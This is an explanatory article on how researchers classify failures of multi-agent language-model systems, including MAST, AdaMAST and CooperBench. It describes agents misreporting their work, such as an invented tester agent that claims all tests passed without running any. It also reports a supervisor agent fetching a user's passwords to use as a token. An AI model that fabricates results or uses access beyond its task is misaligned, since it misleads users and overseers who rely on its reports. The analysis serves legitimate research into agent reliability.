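# Empirical failure taxonomies of multi-agent language-model systems

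## Multi-agent systems, their traces and what counts as a failure

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of language models that work on one task by exchanging messages or files. Developers use these systems to write software, search the web, solve mathematical problems and operate apps, partly in the hope that several models with separate duties will catch mistakes a single model would miss. The systems often fail. To find out how, researchers read the records of individual runs, mark what went wrong and sort the failures into named categories. An empirical failure taxonomy is a set of such categories, defined precisely enough for other readers to apply. The best known is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) after closely reading about 150 runs. It contains 14 failure modes, each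 a pattern that an annotator can mark as present or absent in a run.

### An invented run

In this invented run, a user asks for a program that splits a restaurant bill to the cent among any number of guests, so that the shares add up exactly to the bill. A planner agent, a coder agent and a tester agent take on the job.

1. The planner asks the coder to write the program. It asks the tester to run the program on several bills, among them one of $100.00 for three guests.
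2. The coder writes a program that divides the bill by the number of guests and rounds each share to the nearest cent. For $100.00 and three guests this gives three shares of $33.33, which add up to $99.99.
3. The coder reports that the program is ready.
4. The tester writes that it will now run the program on the planner's list of bills. It never does so. Its next message is that all tests passed.
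5. The planner accepts the report and tells the user that the program works.

In this field, an agent is a language model together with its instructions, a running record of its conversation and the tools it can use. All three agents in the example could run on the same model, but they would still differ in their instructions and tools, since the coder can write files and the tester can execute programs. The planner is also the orchestrator, the agent that splits up the task, assigns the parts and collects the results.

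The harness is the layer of ordinary software around the models. It assembles each model's input text, passes messages, runs the tools that the models call and ends the run. Testing an agent therefore means testing a model and a harness together. The harness can also cause a run to fail by itself. In some of the failures that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the harness printed a final answer after a crash, although no agent had written one.

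The harness also keeps the trace, which is the full log of a run: messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. Some researchers call it a transcript or a trajectory. The traces that Cemri and colleagues read averaged more than 15,000 lines of text. In the invented run, the trace contains the tester's claim that all tests passed, with no tool call before it, so a reader can see that the tester made the result up. The planner had only the tester's message and relied on it without asking for the program's output. Later studies treat this kind of reliance as a separate problem.

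An agent's claims can thus differ from what happened. Anthropic's testing guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end its transcript by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

### Kinds of team

Some of the systems in the failure studies imitate a software company. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into design, coding and testing, and assigns each subtask to two agents, an instructor and an assistant, who talk until they agree. Only the agreed solution passes to the next phase, which keeps the conversations short but hides from later agents how the earlier ones reached it. The agents in *MetaGPT* (2023) have roles such as product manager, architect and engineer, and follow standard operating procedures modelled on those of human firms.

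Other teams consist of a supervisor and specialists. In *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), an orchestrator directs a web browser agent, a file reader, a coder and a terminal that executes code. Before each step, the orchestrator answers five fixed questions, including whether the task is complete and whether the team is repeating itself. After too many stalled steps, it rewrites the plan. Cemri and colleagues built a similar team on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. Each specialist handles one app, such as e-mail or a music player. Only the supervisor has the user's passwords and contact details, so the specialists have to ask for them.

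AG2, formerly AutoGen, is a conversation framework that developers use to build their own teams of agents. In the design that *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes, an agent replies automatically to each message it receives until a stopping condition is met, such as a limit on the number of replies. The developer chooses the agents, their speaking order and the stopping condition. Many of the AG2 runs in the MAST data come from a small mathematics setup in which a student agent works with an assistant that can run Python code.

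In a debate group, all the agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over multiple rounds, with no division of labour. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 3,211 such debates that failed in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. None of the systems used to develop MAST is a debate group, so its categories come from teams that divide work and pass it between agents.

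### Scores and traces

The usual measure of such a team is its success rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way to check the answers. Cemri and colleagues reported failure rates from 41% to 86.7% on seven open-source systems (the caption of their chart gives six), where a failure is a run that does not achieve the task's objective. The systems in the chart ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rates reflect early 2025 and are not estimates for teams that run on newer models.

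The range also can't be used to rank the systems, because they worked on different benchmarks. In the annotated data, ChatDev and MetaGPT wrote small programs such as tic-tac-toe and Sudoku, while Magentic-One answered questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and file reading. Even a single system's failure rate can vary widely with the tasks. In a separate experiment in the same paper, ChatDev solved 25% of 32 small programming tasks that the researchers had put together, but 89.6% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems from OpenAI.

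Even a fair score doesn't show how a run failed. The invented run would count as one failure, and so would a run in which the coder never delivered a file or one in which the planner misread the request, but each needs a different fix. Cemri and colleagues ran into this limit with Manus, a commercial agent platform. They found that it solved 60% of their programming tasks, but they could not diagnose the other 40% because the platform may not give outsiders its full traces.

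Successful runs can also contain mistakes that their scores don't show. Fourney and colleagues found dead ends and missed opportunities in the logs of Magentic-One even where the final answer was right. Reading the logs by hand took too long, so they had GPT-4o write a post-mortem of each run and group the causes it found. The most common was persisting with actions that did not work, followed by accepting a task as complete without a thorough check. Pitre and colleagues later took 500 debates that had ended in a correct answer and had a language model look for errors without knowing the result. It found at least one in 91.2% of them. The figure depends on how small an error the model counts, but it still means that an error in a trace cannot by itself explain why a run failed.

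### Faults, errors and failures

Computer engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. They added that many errors never reach the outside of the system.

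Wang and colleagues applied these definitions to agents. In the invented run, the fault is the coder's decision to round each share separately. It produces an error, a file containing a program that loses a cent on some bills. The failure occurs only at step 5, when the team delivers that program to the user. If the tester had run the $100.00 case and the coder had then corrected the rounding, the fault and the error would still have occurred, but there would have been no failure.

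The planner's belief that the tests passed is also an error, and conventional software checks miss errors of this kind. A checksum, for example, would confirm that the tester's message arrived as written, even though the message was false. According to Wang and colleagues, one of the main differences between agents and older systems is that part of an agent's state consists of statements, whose correctness depends on what they mean and where they came from.

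The term "failure mode" fits this vocabulary badly, because MAST's modes describe patterns in a trace whether or not the run fails. In the engineers' terms, many of them are errors. In a small comparison, Cemri and colleagues had a language model label ChatDev runs without telling it which had succeeded. It marked incorrect verification in 20% of the successful runs and 25% of the failed ones. It marked information withholding in 5% of the failed runs and none of the successful ones.

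When a run fails, researchers distinguish the symptom, where the failure becomes visible, from the origin, the earliest error that led to it. In the invented run, the symptom is the faulty program the user receives at step 5, and the origin is the rounding at step 2. An annotator who read only the last messages would probably blame the tester or the planner, which both performed badly but did not introduce the error.

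However, counting only the earliest error in each run leaves out independent faults that come later. The coder's rounding did not cause the tester's false report, and without that report the bad program might never have reached the user. Wang and colleagues therefore kept a separate entry for a second, causally independent fault that also contributed to the failure, and they needed it in 34 of the 95 failed runs they analysed.

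### Three ways to count one failure

An annotator could reasonably give the invented run three MAST labels, one from each of the taxonomy's categories. The program violates the user's requirement that the shares add up, so it disobeys the task specification, which MAST places under system design. The tester announces a test but does not run it. This mismatch between reasoning and action falls under inter-agent misalignment. Nobody checks the program, which falls under task verification.

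Three different percentages follow from these labels. A category's label share is its percentage of all the labels that annotators gave. Its run share is the percentage of failed runs in which it appears at least once, and its origin share is the percentage of failed runs whose earliest error belongs to it. For a data set that consists of the invented run alone, the figures are these:

| Category | Label share | Run share | Origin share |
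|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Task verification | 33% | 100% | 0% |

Verification accounts for a third of this failure, all of it or none of it, depending on the counting method. A category's label share also depends on how many other labels the run receives. If the annotator added a fourth label, say for a repeated step, verification's label share would drop from 33% to 25%, even though the tester had behaved the same way. Its run share would not change, but run shares can add up to far more than 100% because one run can show several problems.

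The percentages Cemri and colleagues give for their 14 failure modes add up to about 100, so they are shares of all labels assigned rather than of runs. A run often carries several labels, so the percentage of runs with absent or incomplete verification could be considerably higher than the 8.2% reported for that mode.

The counts also differ widely in real data. Wang and colleagues assigned MAST modes to their 95 failed runs, averaging 2.9 modes per run, and separately recorded the phase of work in which each failure began. Incorrect verification appeared in 44 runs (46%), but those 44 labels make up only about 16% of all labels. Only 9 of the 95 failures (9%) began while an agent was checking a result or deciding whether the work was complete. This last figure is approximate, because the study's phases do not match MAST's categories exactly and a language model did the annotation without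 a human check of its agreement. That uncertainty would have to be very large to account for the gap between 46% and 9%. Most of the gap arises because a check can go wrong at the end of a run whose first error occurred much earlier.

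## How traces are turned into failure categories

Cemri and colleagues derived MAST's 14 failure modes from the traces using grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967. Researchers using this method draw categories from the material they read instead of starting with a hypothesis to test. Six expert annotators each spent more than 20 hours reading the traces. If they divided the roughly 150 traces among themselves, 20 hours each comes to about 50 minutes per trace, or five lines a second for a log of 15,000 lines, so they probably skimmed much of each log.

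### From marked passages to a list of modes

Grounded theorists choose cases for variety rather than at random, a practice called theoretical sampling. Cemri and colleagues chose five systems that differ in purpose and organisation: MetaGPT, ChatDev, AG2, the team of app specialists on AppWorld, and HyperAgent, in which a planner directs a navigator, an editor and an executor to repair software. They gave each system the kind of task its developers had built it for, such as bug reports from real projects for HyperAgent and school mathematics for AG2, and collected at least 30 traces from each. This kind of sample is good for finding many sorts of failure but less suited to estimating how common they are, because it includes a similar number of traces from each system regardless of how much people use it.

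The annotators began with open coding, in which a reader marks a passage of a trace, gives it a short label (a code) and writes a memo about it. In the invented bill-splitting run, a reader might mark the tester's last message with the code "reports tests it did not run". If a reviewer in the next trace does run the program, but only on one easy input, the reader compares this passage with the existing code and decides whether it shows the same problem or a new one. Grounded theorists call this constant comparison. Here it would probably lead to two codes, one for missing checks and one for weak checks.

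The annotators kept analyzing traces until new ones brought no further insights, a point known as saturation. They then grouped related codes into failure modes and the modes into categories. But saturation holds only for the kinds of system in the sample. Even if another 30 ChatDev traces added nothing, a trace from a debate group could require a new mode.

Cemri and colleagues revised their failure definitions before settling on 14 modes. An early list in their March 2025 preprint had 15, including inefficient sequential execution and disruptive backtracking, which they later dropped. They added loss of conversation history to the final list. They also regrouped the modes for bad checking. The early list had one mode for weak checks and another for missing or incorrect checks, while the final list has one for missing or incomplete checks and another for incorrect checks.

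The team deliberately removed inefficiency from MAST's failure modes to keep the taxonomy focused on whether the task gets done. In one AppWorld trace, the orchestrator and the Spotify agent took ten rounds of conversation to fetch the first ten songs of a playlist, one at a time, although the agent could have fetched all ten in a single call. Such waste can multiply a run's cost by ten or more.

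### Agreement between annotators

Categories are of little use if two readers of the same trace label it differently. The usual measure of agreement in this field is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of decisions on which the two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned "present" labels at random, at their own observed rate. If the annotators mark shares *a* and *b* of the decisions as present, then pₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). A kappa of 0 means the annotators agree no more than chance would predict, and a kappa of 1 means they always agree. In MAST, a decision is whether one mode is present in one trace, so each trace requires 14 decisions.

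Three annotators labelled traces in three rounds, with five new traces in each. In the first round they used the initial definitions and reached a kappa of only 0.24, about a quarter of the way from chance to full agreement. They then discussed the five traces and split, merged, added, deleted or reworded modes until they agreed on every mode in every trace. Because they had fitted the definitions to those traces, they needed new ones to test agreement. The second round used traces from five different systems, and the average kappa was 0.92. In the third round, with the same definitions, it was 0.84. Resolving disagreements took about ten hours in all.

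The paper's headline figure is a kappa of 0.88 on 15 traces, but it most likely covers only the ten traces of the last two rounds. It is exactly the average of those rounds' scores, 0.92 and 0.84, whereas the average of all three rounds would be 0.67. The three annotators had also just spent hours settling what each definition meant, so newcomers with only the written definitions might agree less.

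Cemri and colleagues then tested the finished taxonomy on two systems they had not used to develop it. They ran Magentic-One on GAIA, and they ran OpenManus, an open-source system inspired by Manus, on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They obtained a kappa of 0.79 without further changes to the definitions. The paper describes this figure in one passage as agreement between annotators and in another as the LLM annotator's agreement with humans, so it is unclear which it measures.

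In either case, kappa measures how consistently annotators apply the categories, not whether the categories cover every failure. If a new system failed in a way that fits none of the 14 modes, every annotator would mark all 14 as absent, so they would agree perfectly and kappa would not fall.

### The LLM annotator and a worked kappa

Human labelling was too slow for a large collection, so Cemri and colleagues built an LLM annotator, a language model that receives a trace and the category definitions and assigns the labels. They used o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and tested it against the experts' labels from the third round. With definitions alone, it reached an accuracy of 0.89 and a kappa of 0.58. After the researchers added examples of the failure modes to its instructions, it reached these figures:

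- Accuracy, the share of all decisions that matched the experts': 0.94
- Recall, the share of the experts' "present" labels that it found: 0.77
- Precision, the share of its own "present" labels that the experts shared: 0.833
- Cohen's kappa: 0.77

The first three figures are enough to work out how often the experts marked a mode as present. Let *p* be that share of all decisions. The annotator found 0.77*p* and missed 0.23*p*. The labels it found make up 83.3% of its "present" labels, so it gave 0.77*p* / 0.833 = 0.924*p* such labels in total, of which 0.154*p* were wrong. Its errors therefore add up to 0.23*p* + 0.154*p* = 0.384*p*. An accuracy of 0.94 means that errors make up 0.06 of all decisions, so *p* = 0.06 / 0.384, or about 0.156. For every 1,000 decisions, this gives the following counts:

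| | Experts: present | Experts: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator: present | 120 | 24 | 144 |
| Annotator: absent | 36 | 820 | 856 |
| Total | 156 | 844 | 1,000 |

The two sides agree on 120 + 820 = 940 decisions, so pₒ = 0.940. Chance agreement is pₑ = 0.144 × 0.156 + 0.856 × 0.844 = 0.745. Kappa is then (0.940 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.76, which matches the published 0.77 to within the rounding of the inputs.

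Accuracy alone is misleading here because the expected chance agreement is high. Only about 16% of decisions are positive, so an annotator that always answered "absent" would be right about 84% of the time without reading any traces. Its expected chance agreement would also be about 84%, so its kappa would be 0. Kappa rose by 0.19 when accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.94.

The test was small. The paper's method section refers to the third round, which had five traces and thus 70 decisions, while the introduction of the March 2025 version mentions ten traces, or 140 decisions. If the experts labelled 16% of the decisions "present", they gave between 11 and 22 such labels, so one more miss would lower recall by roughly five to nine percentage points. With so few labels, the test can't show how well the annotator recognises each of the 14 modes, some of which may not have occurred at all.

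The model gave almost as many labels as the experts (144 against 156), but if it tends to miss one mode and overuse another, their percentages will still shift. Cemri and colleagues found that the three categories correlated only weakly with each other, at 0.17 to 0.32, which they took as evidence that the categories capture different problems. Some individual modes with similar symptoms correlated at up to 0.63, and they warned that an automatic annotator might confuse them.

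The model then labelled most of the collection, which had grown to 1,642 traces by the final version. The published frequencies therefore come mainly from its labels, although humans wrote the definitions. This division of labour is sensible as long as readers don't take the 0.88 agreement between experts as a measure of the frequencies' accuracy.

### Category totals and how they changed

In the final version, the percentages for individual modes sum to about 44% for system design issues, 32% for inter-agent misalignment and 24% for task verification. These totals are shares of all labels, so they add up to 100%.

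Readers may come across different totals, because Cemri and colleagues revised the paper several times during 2025:

| Version | Traces | Name of the first category | First category | Inter-agent misalignment | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 151 | Specification and system design failures | 37% | 31% | 31% |
| April 2025 | More than 200 | Specification issues | 42% | 37% | 21% |
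| October 2025 | 1,642 | System design issues | 44% | 32% | 24% |

In March 2025 the taxonomy was still called MASFT, and its third category was "task verification and termination". An intermediate version by Cemri and colleagues mentions more than 1,000 traces and keeps the name "specification issues". *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on multi-agent systems, still uses the March 2025 category names.

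All 14 percentages in the March version correspond to whole numbers of labels out of 382. For example, 15.2% is 58 labels and 1.57% is 6. The annotators therefore gave 382 labels, or about 2.5 per trace. The April percentages similarly fit a total of 601 labels, or about three per trace.

The verification share fell from 31% to 21% because labels in the other two categories rose from 262 to 473, while verification labels barely changed, from 120 to 128. Labels for incorrect verification dropped from 52 to 40 even though the collection grew, so the team must have relabeled or removed some of the first traces. A change in these percentages from one version to the next is therefore not evidence that agents became better at checking their work.

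The new name for the first category also matters because it suggests a cause. When a team disobeys the task specification, an annotator can see the violation in the trace, but usually not the reason for it. Cemri and colleagues listed four possible reasons: a flaw in the system's roles or workflow, a poor prompt from the user, a model that misunderstood the instruction, and a model that understood it but did not follow it. Only the first is plainly a matter of system design. The 44% is therefore best read as the share of labels in the category, which may differ from the share of failures that a better design would prevent.

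### AdaMAST: a new taxonomy for each system

A fixed list like MAST cannot cover every failure that depends on a particular subject or division of labour. An agent that solves physics problems may produce a derivation that is numerically consistent but violates a physical law. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with AdaMAST, a pipeline in which language models write a separate taxonomy for each system from that system's own traces, without humans writing the codes or annotating the traces.

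The researchers fixed only three headings, which correspond to places where a developer could intervene. System-level codes call for a repair to the harness or the orchestration, role-specific codes for a change to one agent's role, and domain-specific codes for more knowledge of the subject. The pipeline fills in the headings in several steps:

1. A language model studies a sample of traces to identify the subject matter, the common errors and the roles that the agents play.
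2. It proposes codes under each heading, in two passes.
3. It removes duplicates, checks that each code has a suitable name and stands under the right heading, and looks for gaps.
4. Four language models apply the draft to traces that the pipeline has held back for this purpose. If they disagree too much, the pipeline revises the taxonomy and tries again.

In 203 runs of the first three steps, the median number of codes fell from 24 proposed to 20. The process resembles grounded theory, but only the role-specific codes come entirely from the traces. For the system-level and domain-specific headings, the model first suggests broad kinds of error and then keeps those that the traces support.

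The last step replaces the human labelling rounds of MAST. In each round, the four models independently look for errors in five traces, then reconcile their findings and discuss the codes. The pipeline accepts the taxonomy once the models' average pairwise kappa reaches 0.75 and a separate coverage score reaches 0.70. It allows up to five rounds and can merge, add or relabel codes between them. The coverage score addresses a gap in the MAST procedure, where failures outside the list would not have lowered agreement. However, the kappa threshold is easier to reach because it applies to broad failure areas, not to individual codes. Cemri and colleagues note that meeting these thresholds shows only that annotators can apply a taxonomy consistently, not that its codes are correct.

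The resulting taxonomies differ a great deal. Across six domains, two taxonomies had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.14, meaning they shared 14% of all the codes that appeared in either. Some of the difference could be in wording, since a model may describe the same failure in two ways. When the researchers grouped the codes into general families, such as looping or running out of context, the overlap rose to 0.50. The systems thus seem to share many broad problems but differ in the details.

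Tailored codes have so far brought modest gains over MAST. In one experiment, a software agent paused at set points to check its own work on 50 programming tasks. It solved 25 tasks without these checks, 30 with free-text reflection, 34 with MAST as a checklist and 35 with AdaMAST's tailored codes. In a second experiment, with a different agent and three repetitions, the success rates were 64.0% without a checklist, 67.3% with MAST and 70.7% with AdaMAST.

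The number of codes assigned to a run only weakly indicates whether it succeeded. The researchers applied AdaMAST codes to all 85 attempts at 17 tasks that an agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Failed attempts received a median of four codes, and successful ones a median of three.

### A test against expert labels

Cemri and colleagues used TRAIL, a benchmark of 117 agent traces from GAIA tasks, to test whether the induced codes match human judgement. Four software engineers had labelled the errors in these traces using a hand-written list of 20 categories. AdaMAST produced 29 codes for the same traces without access to the engineers' labels. A panel of four language models then labelled the traces twice with the same prompts, once using TRAIL's categories and once using the induced codes. The researchers sorted all labels into three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system)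 and compared the panel's areas with the engineers'.

The panel reached a kappa of 0.682 with the induced codes and 0.516 with TRAIL's own categories. The difference is surprising because the engineers had used TRAIL's categories. The induced codes may have scored higher because they are narrower. Several of them often correspond to a single TRAIL category, and a model may match a trace to a specific description more easily than to a broad one.

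Agreement rose further, to 0.725, when the models had to point to evidence in the trace for each label and discuss their answers. But this figure and the 0.682 follow different voting rules. For the 0.682, a label counted if one of the four models gave it, and for the 0.725, two had to agree. The full results with the induced codes show how much the rule matters:

| Procedure | One vote needed | Two votes needed | Three votes needed |
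|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts as for TRAIL's categories | 0.682 | 0.500 | 0.307 |
| Evidence and discussion | 0.761 | 0.725 | 0.645 |

Evidence and discussion helped under every rule, and with two votes the improvement was much larger than in the headline figures. The first procedure reached 0.682 only under the most lenient rule, so that figure is weak evidence of how well the models would do if they had to agree first.

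The larger limitation is that all these values concern only three broad areas. On TRAIL's 20 finer categories, the panel's agreement with the engineers was only about 0.34. The individual models did no better, at 0.30 to 0.33, even after citing evidence and discussing the traces. Yet their agreement with each other on the same categories was 0.59 to 0.79. They had converged on labels that often differed from the engineers', so agreement among language models is weak evidence that an expert would choose the same detailed label.

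## Failures of specification and coordination

Eleven of MAST's 14 failure modes concern how a team carries out its instructions or how its agents work together. Cemri and colleagues classify five as system design issues and six as inter-agent misalignment. The table gives each mode's share of the labels.

| Mode | Definition | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| FM-1.1 Disobey task specification | The team violates a requirement or constraint of the task | 11.8% |
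| FM-1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent departs from its assigned role and may act like a different agent | 1.5% |
| FM-1.3 Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats steps that are already complete | 15.7% |
| FM-1.4 Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out and the agent returns to an earlier point in the conversation | 2.8% |
| FM-1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | The agents do not recognise when their interaction should end | 12.4% |
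| FM-2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason and may lose its progress | 2.2% |
| FM-2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent faces unclear or incomplete data and does not ask for more | 6.8% |
| FM-2.3 Task derailment | The work drifts away from the objective of the task | 7.4% |
| FM-2.4 Information withholding | An agent has information that could affect its teammates' decisions and does not share it | 0.85% |
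| FM-2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards a teammate's input or recommendation | 1.9% |
| FM-2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's actions do not match its own reasoning | 13.2% |

The four most common failure modes in the MAST taxonomy are step repetition (1.3), reasoning-action mismatch (2.6), unawareness of termination conditions (1.5) and disobeying the task specification (1.1). Together they make up 53% of all labels. Most labels in the second category, inter-agent misalignment, describe failures that do not require a second agent. Only information withholding and ignored input have definitions that involve another agent, and together they account for 2.75% of all labels, less than a tenth of the category.

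One of the AG2 runs shows that a misalignment label can apply to an error made by a single agent. The assistant was asked how much a man spent on goats and cows at a market. It correctly calculated $4,500, but then calculated how much money the man had left and gave that amount, $5,500, as its answer. Cemri and colleagues list this as task derailment. The only other participant was a proxy agent that passed on the question and ran the assistant's code.

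### Repetition and failure to stop

Step repetition is the most common failure mode. In one example, HyperAgent had to fix a bug in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The planner repeated a paragraph of its reasoning word for word, and the navigator later did the same with its code search plan. The agents never reproduced the bug and took unrelated steps to find something to edit. The planner then asked the editor to draft advice for the user, such as upgrading matplotlib or drawing points instead of lines, and decided to wait for the user's reply.

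Cemri and colleagues gave this run three labels: step repetition, conversation reset and disobeyed role specification. The repeated paragraphs are easy to see, but their cause is unclear. The model may have copied text from its own record, or the harness may have dropped the messages that showed the step was complete. A developer would fix the first problem by changing the model or its instructions, and the second by changing the harness.

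An AG2 run illustrates unawareness of termination conditions. The problem asked about gift bows but didn't state how much ribbon there was or how much each bow needed. The assistant correctly replied that it could not solve the problem. The proxy agent answered with a standard message telling it to continue until it needed to run a calculation or had an answer to put in a box. The assistant repeated that information was missing, and the proxy sent the same message again.

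The team's original instructions had no procedure for an unsolvable problem. A later version required the assistant to put "None" in the box when data were missing, which would let the conversation end. The model had already reached the right conclusion in this run, so the fault lay mainly in the stopping rule.

Cemri and colleagues describe unawareness of termination conditions and information withholding as two of the more "fatal" failure modes because they appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. The evidence for this is thin, however. Their percentages are consistent with 30 runs each of ChatDev and MetaGPT, with 22 successes and 38 failures in total. If those counts are right, unawareness of termination conditions appeared in four failed runs and information withholding in two.

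### Disobeyed instructions and mismatched actions

To illustrate how a system can disobey a task specification, Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev to write Wordle, a game in which players guess a new five-letter word each day. ChatDev's program chose its words from a fixed list. The researchers then asked explicitly for a program that had no fixed word bank and selected a new word at random each day. ChatDev again used a fixed list, and the second program also had new errors.

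The researchers concluded that the failure came from how the system interprets specifications, because a clearer prompt had not helped. But their test does not separate the effect of the system from that of the model. GPT-4o might have written a fixed word list even when working alone, since a program without such a list needs another source of words, such as an online dictionary. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have had to give the same prompt to a single agent.

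The label for disobeying task specifications also poorly predicts whether a run succeeds. The LLM annotator applied it to about four of 12 successful MetaGPT runs and three of 18 failed ones. Some violations may have been too minor to matter to the people who judged the programs, or the annotator may have been wrong.

Reasoning-action mismatch covers cases where an agent announces an action and then doesn't take it, like the tester in the bill-splitting example, or takes a different one. An annotator can usually spot this in one agent's part of the trace, without knowing what its teammates knew. The label doesn't record whether a teammate relied on the result.

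The boundary between failure to ask for clarification and other failure modes is not always clear. In one AppWorld run, the task was to give five stars to every song in a user's Spotify playlists. The Spotify agent asked the supervisor for an access token, a temporary code that lets a program use an account. The supervisor wrote that it needed to find the token, but then called a function that lists the user's passwords, and the team used the password as the token. Cemri and colleagues present this as a failure to ask for clarification, but a reader could also call it a reasoning-action mismatch, because the supervisor said it needed a token and then retrieved passwords.

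### Information that stays with one agent

Another AppWorld run failed because two agents each had only part of the information needed to log in. The phone agent had the phone app's documentation, which specified the username format, and the supervisor had the user's account details. The phone agent did not pass on the format and the supervisor did not ask for it, so the team repeatedly failed to log in. Cemri and colleagues use this run to illustrate information withholding, although it also includes a failure to ask for clarification.

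In the other main example, HyperAgent was working on a matplotlib bug that blocked input to sliders and buttons. The navigator's job was to find the relevant code, but in its reasoning it also worked out a possible fix, which was to redraw the figure after each slider change. Its message to the planner included the code but not the fix.

The run received two labels, one for information withholding and one for disobeyed role specification, the latter because proposing fixes was not the navigator's job. Enforcing roles more firmly could make withholding more likely, since an agent that keeps strictly to its role has a reason not to report ideas outside it. A better remedy would be to let the navigator report ideas without acting on them.

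Later in the same run, the executor noted that its earlier output was only an example. The planner thanked it for running the test and treated the test as passed.

Withholding may be more common than its recorded share of 0.85%. To recognise it, an annotator has to find information in one agent's record, see that a teammate needed it and check that no message passed it on. If the harness doesn't save an agent's private reasoning, the evidence is missing. Cemri and colleagues warn that missing information can look the same whether an agent withheld it, ignored it or lost it from its history.

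"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" explains such failures as a collapse of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others know and need to know. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent can make message formats compatible. But the agents in these runs already shared a framework and wrote to each other in ordinary language, so the phone agent could have sent the username format at any time.

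### Organisation or model?

Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures result more from how the system is organised than from the model. They expect that better models alone will not remove all the failures in MAST. They draw on research into human organisations, including the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), to argue that a badly structured organisation can fail catastrophically even if its members are highly capable.

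"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" attributes many failures to system design, based mainly on runs in which the design changed and the model stayed the same. With GPT-4o on the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures in system design and misalignment between agents than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many in verification. Changing ChatDev's design while keeping the same model raised its success rate by up to 15.6 percentage points.

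The failures also depend on the model, even when the design stays the same. Within MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer system-design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and fewer misalignment failures.

A further set of 400 runs makes it possible to compare the two effects. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT 100 times each with two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion parameters) and CodeLlama (7 billion). The table adds up their counts for individual modes:

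| System and model | System design | Misalignment | Verification | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, Qwen | 230 | 34 | 29 | 293 |
| MetaGPT, Qwen | 51 | 32 | 130 | 213 |
| ChatDev, CodeLlama | 361 | 279 | 161 | 801 |
| MetaGPT, CodeLlama | 304 | 139 | 137 | 580 |

Replacing Qwen with CodeLlama multiplied the number of labels by about 2.7 in both systems, while replacing MetaGPT with ChatDev multiplied it by about 1.4 with both models. The choice of model made the larger difference here, but CodeLlama is much weaker than Qwen, and a more closely matched pair would probably have differed less. The two system designs are also quite similar, since both imitate a software company.

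Design had a much larger effect on some individual failure modes. With Qwen, the annotator marked unawareness of termination conditions in 94 of 100 ChatDev runs and three MetaGPT runs. But MetaGPT had premature termination in 47 runs and ChatDev in one, so switching from ChatDev to MetaGPT would largely have replaced late stopping with early stopping. With CodeLlama, MetaGPT's count for unawareness of termination conditions rose from three to 76. MetaGPT's standard procedures seem to prevent this fault only when the model is good enough to follow them.

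The number of system-design failures also varies with the task. Cemri and colleagues ran AG2 on three benchmarks with the same organisation and the same model, GPT-4o. The average number of system-design labels per run was 0.53 for school mathematics, 1.06 for MMLU's general-knowledge questions and 1.19 for olympiad problems.

Their own explanation also suggests that the failures come partly from the model. They propose training models to infer what other agents need to know, which would be unnecessary if the failures came only from the team's structure. None of these comparisons includes a single agent doing the same work, so they cannot show how many failures come from using a team.

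### CooperBench: one agent against two

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Stanford University and SAP, makes that comparison. It gives pairs of coding agents 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source projects in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. In each task, the two agents start from the same version of a program and each adds a different feature. The researchers wrote a joint solution to confirm that the features are compatible. However, the features usually affect the same parts of the code, and their separate reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of the tasks.

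The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, so that the difficulty comes mainly from combining them. A run proceeds as follows:

1. Each agent receives the description of its own feature only and works in its own copy of the program, which its partner cannot see.
2. The agents can write to each other at any time. A message appears in the partner's input at its next step.
3. Each agent can take up to 100 actions.
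4. The evaluation software merges the two sets of changes. If the standard merge fails, it tries to keep both sides, and then uses a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts.
5. The task counts as solved only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

In the solo condition, one agent adds both features. All five models did worse in pairs:

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Relative drop |
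|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 27% |

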